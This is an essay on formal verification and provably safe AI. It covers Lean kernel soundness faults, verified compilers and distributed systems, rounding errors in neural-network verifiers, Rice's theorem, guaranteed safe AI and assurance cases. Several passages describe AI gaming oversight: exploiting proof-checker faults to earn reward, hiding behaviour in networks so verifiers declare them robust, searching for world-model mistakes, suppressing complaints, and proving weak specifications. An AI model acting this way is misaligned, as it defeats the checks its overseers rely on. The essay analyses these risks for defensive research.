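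The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's description of its own contents. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. If the description gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the parser requests that much memory and the program crashes. The standard unzip program avoids this by first comparing the stated size with the real size of the file.

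So one fault was in the trusted base and the other in unverified neighbouring code. Gopinathan reports no memory errors in the verified code, but that is not entirely due to the theorem. Lean's type system prevents most memory errors in any program, and the unverified parser had none either. The theorem rules out a different kind of error, in which the program silently returns the wrong data.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

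Every Lean proof must pass the kernel, a small program that checks each step. A fault in the kernel can be worse than one in the runtime, because it may let Lean accept a false theorem. Logicians call this a soundness fault.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody had proved or disproved it when, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof, written with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

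Three days later Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after his report. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define new data types, which may have parameters. When one type is nested inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition and checks that definition. A parameter that the original definition never uses disappears from the auxiliary one, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Kumar's disproof had an invalid expression in such a parameter. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send definitions straight to the kernel.

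The version of nanoda that accepted the disproof did check that place, but an unrelated fault let the hidden expression through. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed that fault about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because it copies the kernel's treatment of such definitions. A second checker is therefore most useful when its developers wrote it independently of the first.

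In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) lists all versions up to 4.31.0 as affected and says that no stable release contained the repair by 2 August. But Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026) date version 4.32.2, which contains the repair, to 28 July. If those notes are right, versions 4.32.0 and 4.32.1 were presumably affected too.

Brossard also quotes de Moura's comment, "This is going to keep happening," and it did. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released in August, list five soundness faults, including Kumar's and one that Patrick Hulin had found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0, released in September, repaired three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. According to that version's notes, nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of these three faults.

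People have also found soundness faults in Isabelle, another proof assistant, as its creator, Lawrence Paulson, mentions in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic.

Selsam's three faults and Kumar's all require a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing an honest proof is very unlikely to run into one. They matter more when the proof comes from a source the user doesn't trust. Proof-carrying code is meant for that situation, as are programs that an AI supplies with their own proofs. If developers train an AI by rewarding it for every proof that Lean accepts, exploiting a fault earns the same reward as a real proof.

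### A different fault in September

*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another false proof. The theorem is true, but its real proof is extremely long. The fault behind this false proof is different from the one behind the Collatz disproof, and it isn't in the kernel.

One error in Lean concerns a function that extracts part of a text. Proofs normally use the function's logical definition, while the computer runs compiled code. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Using a Lean option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, Trail of Bits proved that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

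All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. The Lean team fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself after five days. Version 4.34.0 includes both fixes. Listing the false proof's assumptions in Lean shows that it relied on compiled code. Proofs that don't use this option don't depend on the compiler.

A running Lean program always uses the compiled versions of its functions, even if its proof uses only their logical definitions. Suppose a home robot has a monitor, written and verified in Lean, that cuts the recipient's name out of each email before looking for consent. Nobody would trigger the known mismatch between the two versions of the cutting function by accident, but any mismatch could make the monitor behave in a way that its proof rules out.

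### Compilers

Most programs depend on an unverified compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) measured how often compilers go wrong. Their program, Csmith, generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

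"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown errors. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the popular compiler GCC, for example, mistranslated a short program so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found errors in it too, including some that silently produced incorrect code, but these were in parts without a proof. They then tested a development version for about six years of processor time, and Csmith found no mistranslations in it. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their conclusion that CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors they found in every other compiler they tested.

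This comparison is more informative than the lean-zip test because the team used the same method to test verified and unverified programs that do the same job. But they point out that a verified compiler is only as good as the specifications of its source and target languages, which are complex and error-prone.

### Distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 errors in three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, for example to keep copies of the same records consistent.

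| Where the error was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't guarantee that a server carries out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool report an incorrect program as verified |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A user could smuggle extra commands into a request to Verdi |
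| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months of searching |

Many of the 11 errors in the connecting code can also be described as wrong assumptions. For instance, Verdi's server crashed when the network delivered only part of a request. The verified code assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and the unverified connecting code did not ensure that it did.

One of Chapar's errors shows how such a mismatch could cause a system to break an ethical rule. Chapar's server code relied on each message from another server arriving only once, but it used a communication method that can deliver duplicates. Suppose a care home kept its consent records on these servers. A resident consents to the release of her medical notes at 9:00 and withdraws her consent at 10:00. At 11:00, a delayed duplicate of the first message arrives, and the server changes her record back to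 "consents". A monitor that checks this record would then release her notes, even though the monitor's own proof would still be valid.

### Rounding errors in proofs about neural networks

Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A common 32-bit format has about seven significant decimal digits, and above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can represent only every second whole number. Suppose a fall detector reports a fall whenever this score is positive:

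(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

If x lies between 0.6 and 1, the exact score is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. This proves that the detector always reports a fall. But on the computer, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, so the score is −0.5 and the detector never reports one. If the computer subtracted the two large numbers first, it would get the right answer.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues deliberately used numbers of very different sizes to hide unwanted behaviour in a network, which a verifier then declared robust. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that verification can also fail for a network that wasn't designed to defeat it. They found images that a network mislabelled, even though the images lay inside regions where a verifier had proved the label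 correct.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the wider bounds may still not cover the network as deployed, because processors differ in the order and precision with which they add numbers. They built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

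Rounding can break a privacy guarantee as well. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics, so that the results barely depend on any one person. The usual proof assumes that the noise can take any value, but rounding leaves gaps between the possible values, and Ilya Mironov showed that an observer can use these gaps to recover information about individuals. A June 2026 presentation from Lean's developers describes one response, SampCert, which Amazon uses in its service for analysing shared data. SampCert generates noise with programs proved correct in more than 12,000 lines of Lean. The deployed version doesn't use Lean's compiler, so users have to trust a smaller, purpose-built translator instead.

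Until August 2026, people could prove almost nothing in Lean about calculations with floating-point (rounded) numbers, because Lean treated them as an opaque type. Version 4.33.0 added a logical model of them, so people can now prove that 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3. The developers tested the model against real computer arithmetic on a standard set of test cases, but did not prove that the two always agree.

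### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Long before most of these cases, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians hardly ever derive a theorem step by step from axioms. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also expected the specifications of real programs to be as long and untidy as the programs themselves, and to change so often that proofs would soon be out of date.

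Defenders of verification reply that nobody needs to read a proof that a machine can check. People need to understand the theorem and trust the checker, and many thousands of proofs share the same checker.

Writing such proofs was long too much work for most purposes. In 2008 the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that formalizing one page of a textbook took about a week's work. AI has changed this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read it all, but the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

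That confidence depends on a system whose developers had repaired at least eight soundness faults since July. But the repair process resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, although many people now examine the program that checks proofs instead of reading each proof themselves. Kumar published a suspicious proof, Gopinathan isolated the fault, another developer reviewed the repair, and others maintain rival checkers.

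Their point about specifications has held up better. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes companies that hope to use AI to verify ordinary software in hours or days instead of years. Somebody still has to specify how each application should behave, and its designers can't anticipate everything that people will do with it. Lipton's view of verification may have softened. The 2019 post that quotes the CompCert result appeared on his blog, under a heading that presents formal methods as a screen against bugs.

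The philosopher James Fetzer objected on other grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof is about an abstract object, such as an algorithm or an ideal machine, whereas a running program is a physical process. People can deduce from axioms how an ideal machine behaves, but only experience can tell them whether a real machine obeys those axioms, and experience never gives certainty. Smith had made a similar point about models of the world outside the computer. Lean's runtime illustrates the gap Fetzer described. In arithmetic, 24 + n is always larger than n, but on the machine the sum could be 23.

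Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that the article was ill-informed and dangerous. Critics replied that Fetzer was attacking a claim serious researchers did not make. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will bear a load also reasons about an ideal bridge, but the calculation is still useful.

Fetzer is right that a proof can't guarantee that a physical machine will work. But an unverified program depends on the same hardware, so his argument is no reason to prefer it. How much a proof helps in practice is an empirical question, and the studies of CompCert and the distributed systems provide some evidence.

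### Errors inside and outside the proved part

These studies support the claim that verified code contains far fewer errors of the kinds its theorems rule out. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified distributed systems in eight months of searching. They also examined known errors in unverified distributed systems and found many in the protocols, even in mature systems. But the evidence comes from only a few programs. Experts wrote them and might have made fewer mistakes than average even without proofs, and the distributed systems were prototypes with few users to report problems.

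A theorem gives no protection outside the proved part. An attacker can crash lean-zip with a 156-byte file, even though they can't make it decompress data incorrectly. The proofs about Bremner and colleagues' ethical component don't cover the code that passes the chosen task to the motors, so an error in that code could make the robot do something that their formulas forbid.

Knowing which parts of a system a proof does not check does help people decide what to test. In the distributed systems, the errors were in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built PK, a set of tools for testing these parts rather than the verified code. PK can automatically detect 13 of the 16 errors.

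## Could a whole AI system ever be proved ethical?

Most of the errors in verified software lay outside the proved parts, so an obvious remedy is to prove more. A proof could in principle extend to the connecting code, the compiler, the neural networks and even a description of the people around the machine. Computer science has shown that no single program can correctly judge every other program. This does not rule out a proof about one particular system, although people often object that it does.

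### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops or runs forever. This is called the halting problem.

Suppose somebody claims to have such a program, called Halts. We can then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program B and uses Halts to check whether B stops when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. If we give Contrary its own text, it runs forever when Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops when Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

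Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost everything a program might do. It covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on its code. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

"This program never does something forbidden" is a property of this kind if the forbidden act is an output, such as a command to unlock the front door for a stranger. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, is short. Suppose a checker could decide whether any robot program ever gives the forbidden command. Take any program B and input w, and write a robot program with two steps:

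1. Run B on w, without any effect on the outside world.
2. If B stops, give the forbidden command.

This robot gives the forbidden command if and only if B stops on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Watching the robot doesn't settle the question either, because B might run for a year and stop the next day.

The theorem allows many proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a robot program that outputs "wait" for every input never unlocks the door.

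### A guard that has to judge any program

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) changed the trolley problem step by step to turn undecidability into a moral dilemma. In their first version, every choice harms somebody. In the next two, one choice is right, but the agent can't know which, because that depends on another person's change of heart or on rust that has jammed a switch.

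In the last version, a robot guard has all the relevant information. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for controlling a railway switch, along with its source code. The guard should release her if the software never sends a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her otherwise. The code determines the right answer, but no robot can work it out for every program she might deliver.

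This remains true even if she promises that her software always responds quickly. Suppose the software receives n signals, simulates the first n steps of some program B, and diverts the train only if B stops within those steps. It always responds in time roughly proportional to n. But whether any sequence of signals leads to a diversion depends on whether B ever stops, so the guard would again have to solve the halting problem.

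Englert and colleagues don't say whether a human guard would do better, and they acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. The dilemma also arises only because the guard has to judge any software it receives. If the railway instead accepted only software that came with a proof that it never diverts a train onto an occupied track, the guard would only have to check the proof, as in proof-carrying code. It would reject some safe software whose developers can't supply a proof, but it would accept dangerous software only if the checker or the specification were faulty.

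Similarly, Englert and colleagues want the law to require producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. They oppose developing autonomous weapons at all and worry that governments could misuse the theorem to excuse a weapon's crimes as unavoidable.

### Systems designed for proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from Rice's theorem and conclude that guarantees should come from the way people build a system. If some basic components have a property, and certain ways of combining them preserve it, every system built from them in those ways has the property too. There are infinitely many such systems, and verifying them doesn't require a universal checker. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, likewise writes in a discussion of Andrew Dickson's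 *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers don't have to verify software in general, because they can design their systems so that verification is possible.

It is hard to find combinations that preserve the property. In Stewart's hiring example, each of the three stages met the 80% fairness standard, but the whole process did not.

Melo and colleagues' simplest design is a runtime monitor that filters the outputs of a model M. A judge function J(i, o) is true if output o is acceptable for input i, and d(i) is a default output that the judge accepts. The filtered system F works like this:

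F(i) = M(i) if J(i, M(i)) is true, and otherwise F(i) = d(i).

Every output of F passes the judge J, however M works. But the proof needs three assumptions. M and J must always finish, since J can't assess an output that never arrives. Every input must have an acceptable default, and a robot that can only intrude on an injured resident or leave her on the floor may not have one. Finally, J must be the right judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining it the main practical difficulty.

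The filter also checks one output at a time, while an AI agent runs its model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Guaranteed halting does not in general make other properties decidable, though they write that it does. The railway software always halts, but no method can decide in general whether it ever diverts a train, because its inputs can be arbitrarily long.

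Halting is enough to make a property decidable if the length of the inputs is also limited, as in Melo and colleagues' own example of a network with inputs of L bits, because one could test all 2ᴸ inputs. But there are usually far too many to test, as with GPT-2's four-token prompts, so a decidable property may still be impractical to check. The same problem applies to the argument that Rice's theorem doesn't cover real computers because their memory is finite.

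Melo and colleagues also make clear that halting doesn't make a system aligned with what people intend, since a harmful program can halt too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for designing AI around proofs is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three parts:

- A world model predicts what will happen in the world as a result of the AI's outputs.
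- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A monitor without a world model can check whether a robot is about to move, and adding a world model lets a verifier also check whether the movement is likely to hurt somebody.

Suppose a home robot proposes to carry hot soup past the resident's bedroom door. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance of a collision. According to the world model, if she steps out, the robot will stop in time in 99% of cases.

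The verdict depends on how the model describes the resident. If it gives a 5% probability that she steps out, the chance of a collision is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, and the verifier accepts the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more cautious model, which lists the things a person might do without giving probabilities. The verifier must then check the plan against each of them. If she does step out, the chance of a collision is 1%, so it rejects the plan. The robot might then propose walking slowly enough to stop in time in 99.95% of cases. The chance of a collision is now at most 0.05% whatever she does, so the verifier accepts the new plan.

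The world model may itself be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a property proved from it holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Strictly, ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has made no errors so far. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of no errors is 99.9% over 1,000 steps. For a robot that acts once a minute for a year, which is 525,600 steps, it falls to 59%. To guarantee 99% for the year, ε would have to be about one in 52 million.

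Nobody knows how to measure ε that precisely for a model of a household. The errors may not be random either. If a model treats glass doors as open space, a planner looking for the shortest route will keep choosing routes through them. An AI that searches thousands of plans for one the verifier accepts may therefore find the model's mistakes more often than by chance. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether events match the model, with a simpler backup system ready to take over. They also suggest limiting each guarantee to a fixed period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down safely.

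Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Their main argument is that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. They want computer chips to run only programs that carry a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones to require proofs before they act.

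That is true, but Fetzer's objection applies here too, because an AI could exploit whatever the formal description of the machine leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify large language models directly, because their inner workings look too messy. They want AI to turn what such models have learned into ordinary programs that come with proofs. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted a procedure for adding numbers from a trained network and wrote it in Python. His team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, unlike most of what a language model does.

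### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, started a programme called Safeguarded AI to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

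ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports the first big change to the programme, which was to stop a competition that would have chosen a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI to software tools for modelling and proof.

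The second change was to the programme's aim, which is now to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, had earlier proposed a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a demonstration. An American military programme called HACMS provides a precedent, as its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

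Ammann's plan describes the toolkit largely as work in progress. The toolkit is meant to include a common language for models of physical and digital systems, a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof, and ways for people to inspect specifications. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools, but not all the money for applications. According to ARIA's funding page, one round of proposals closes on 31 October 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Its first applications are in software, where specifications and world models are easiest to write. Success there would therefore be little evidence that the method can work for a robot that lives with people.

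### Can anyone model people and society?

Dickson's central objection, like Fetzer's, is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

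Living things are much harder to model than landers. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, someone would have to predict what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. Dickson reports that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

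Society may be even harder to model. Designers trying to prove that a chatbot never misleads anyone wouldn't know whose minds to model, because a user could post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a much larger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest, for example, a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a proof needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but not a model of the human body. The reply is fair for that example, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. That verification would require the biology that Dickson says is missing.

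Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers can base their models on them. Another participant objected that nobody who had never seen water freeze could use those laws to predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on approximations fitted to experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the related point that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

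Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs a model that is good enough for only one plan, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers every serious way of causing harm. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model.

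Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so people can challenge them. Dickson wouldn't necessarily disagree. He accepts that formal models can usefully estimate how often a system will fail, but objects to calling these estimates guarantees.

Even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine a buyer receives matches that design. Dickson thinks checking this would take intensive and continuous physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks digital signatures, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase secret keys when they detect tampering. These measures would make later alterations harder to hide, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory. Ammann lists the problem among those that need further research.

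### Nobody has an agreed formula for harm

A specification that forbids harm needs a definition of harm. One example in Ammann's plan is to limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

Suppose a home robot finds the resident injured on the floor and walks past. She is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing, so the robot meets this specification. If the specification compared the outcome with what a competent carer would have achieved, the robot would fail, because a carer would have called an ambulance. This seemingly technical choice of comparison settles for the robot whether allowing harm is as bad as causing it, a question philosophers have long argued about.

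Harm to strangers is hard to specify even when only software is involved. One of Dickson's commenters, who supports proof-carrying code, thinks people will be able to prove that a program does what its author wants. But the program might send an ordinary request to someone else's database and trigger a fault nobody knew about. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every system the program could affect.

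Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two ways around the problem. One is to require a stricter condition that is easier to state, such as the AI having no incentive to influence the outside world, but this makes the AI less useful. The other is to measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as complaints. But an AI under pressure to reduce complaints may learn to discourage people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system it governs is good at planning.

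### When proofs become cheap

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. He thought this would "open the floodgates" to applications in safety. The forecast about proofs has held up well. AI agents have written and verified a compression program, and AI has produced proofs millions of lines long. Dickson had agreed that AI would help with proofs, but expected much less help with models and specifications.

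This distinction affects how much time AI can save. Suppose a team spends 80 days writing a program and its proof, and 20 days on the specification and world model. If AI makes writing the program and proof a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days instead of 100, and the specification and world model take up about 96% of that time. Even if the program and proof took no time, the project would take 20 days.

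Easier proofs are a big improvement for a firewall or a compression program, because the specification is relatively clear and the world model is small. Verification that once took too much work for most software may become routine. For a home robot, easier proofs mostly expose what is still missing. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine both carefully.

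AI can also help with specifications and world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them conflict. For example, an AI could show a care home's residents the case of the robot that walks past an injured person and ask which definition of harm they prefer. It could also write candidate world models and look for observations that contradict them. But a proof derived from a world model can't show that the model fits the world.

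When proofs are easy to produce, it is also tempting to prove the wrong thing. If an AI has to supply both a specification and a proof, a weak specification will be easier to satisfy, and people may not have time to read thousands of specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true only if the checker has no faults the AI can exploit, and the proof covers only what the specification says.

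### Safety and ethical conduct

Suppose all this work succeeds, and somebody proves that a home robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance of injuring anyone in a year. The proof would be very valuable, but it would cover only injuries. A robot that is never switched on would satisfy the specification even better, and a working robot could satisfy it while lying to the resident, reading her medical notes aloud to visitors or ignoring her requests.

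Ethical conduct includes duties to act, to tell the truth and to treat people fairly, and a proof covers these only if the specification states them. Dalrymple and colleagues define "safety" broadly enough to allow such specifications, and mention truthfulness as a possible requirement. The highest level on their scale is a specification that encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts, which nobody has written. Even that wouldn't be a specification of ethical conduct, because people want incompatible things and sometimes want things that are wrong.

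Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable, and ARIA's plan includes research on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. A fair process could give a specification legitimacy, but it couldn't prove the specification morally right, for the same reason that a proof assistant can't settle disputed moral premises.

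## How much confidence should a partial proof add?

Nobody can yet prove that a whole AI system behaves ethically, so anyone deciding whether to use one has to weigh proofs alongside tests, trials and people's judgement. Engineers do this in an assurance case, usually called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

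### A proof inside an assurance case

An assurance case begins with a claim, such as that a home robot enters a bedroom only if the resident consents or is in danger. An argument breaks this into narrower claims, each of which needs evidence. A careful case also lists what the evidence assumes and any known reasons to doubt it. Here is part of an invented case for the robot.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known reason for doubt |
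|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Residents and carers approved them, and a solver found no conflicts | The people consulted speak for the rest | Nobody consulted residents with dementia |
| The ethical component applies the rules | A proof that a computer has checked | The proof is about the installed program | The compiler is unverified |
| The facts it receives are true | The detector recognised 300 staged falls | Staged falls resemble real ones | The actors all fell in good light |

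The proof supports only the second claim. The argument also has to connect the three claims, and there may be a gap between them even when the evidence looks complete. The proof might show that the robot enters whenever "the resident is in danger", while the trials measured how often the detector recognises a person on the floor. A resident choking in her armchair is in danger but not on the floor, so neither the proof nor the trials cover her.

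### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the people assessing the robot estimate a 0.01 chance that the component's logic is wrong, a 0.10 chance that its rules are wrong and a 0.05 chance that its facts are not good enough (these numbers are invented). As with a proof's assumptions, the chance that at least one of the three is faulty is at most the sum, 0.16, so the chance that all three are sound is at least 0.84.

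If the doubts are unrelated, the chance is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.846. Even if they are related, it can't be higher than 0.90, because the rules alone have a 0.10 chance of being wrong.

A perfect proof of the logic removes the 0.01 and raises the lower bound from 0.84 to 0.85. If the team instead put the same effort into consulting residents and halved the doubt about the rules, the bound would rise to 0.89.

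The figure of 0.84 measures how sure the assessors are that the design is sound. It does not mean that the robot misbehaves in 16% of situations, since a mistaken rule about fires does no harm until there is a fire. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. One is about what will happen on a given occasion, such as whether the detector will miss the next fall. The other is about the assessors' knowledge, such as whether the detector's true miss rate is 1% or 3%, and more evidence can reduce it.

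The bound rises by the amount of doubt that the proof removes, so a proof adds much more when the logic is the main source of doubt. Suppose a hospital controls access to medical notes with hundreds of interacting policies. The policies are uncontroversial and the staff records are accurate, but nobody is confident that the program combines the policies correctly.

| Invented example | Doubt about logic | Doubt about rules | Doubt about facts | Bound without proof | Bound with perfect proof |
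|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom robot | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Access to medical notes | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Doubt about the logic should also be higher if attackers can choose the inputs, because they will look for a combination that the programmers overlooked. Assessors often underestimate how much doubt is warranted before anyone attempts a proof. Bremner and colleagues tried to prove that their component always selected something, and they learned only from that attempt that it could select nothing.

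Verified software has contained errors, so no real proof reduces the doubt to zero. For a simple, thoroughly analysed component, Littlewood and Rushby consider a remaining doubt of between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. If the remaining doubt were one in 100, a proof would not improve the bedroom robot's bound, because the assessors had already put their doubt about its logic at that level.

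### A simple channel behind a complicated one

Proofs can add far more confidence when a simple, verified component backs up a complicated one. Littlewood and Rushby's work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main system for shutting down the reactor had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor by itself.

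Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels usually underestimates how often both fail, because a situation that is hard for one channel tends to be hard for the other. Suppose 1% of falls happen behind furniture, and each of two fall detectors misses a tenth of those and no others. Each detector then misses one fall in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But even if their errors behind furniture are unrelated, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all falls, which is one in 10,000.

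Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Instead of asking how often it fails, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect. A perfect channel, in their sense, never fails in a way that matters, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complicated channel A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then:

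P(the system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because either channel can make it safe.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

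If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands on average.

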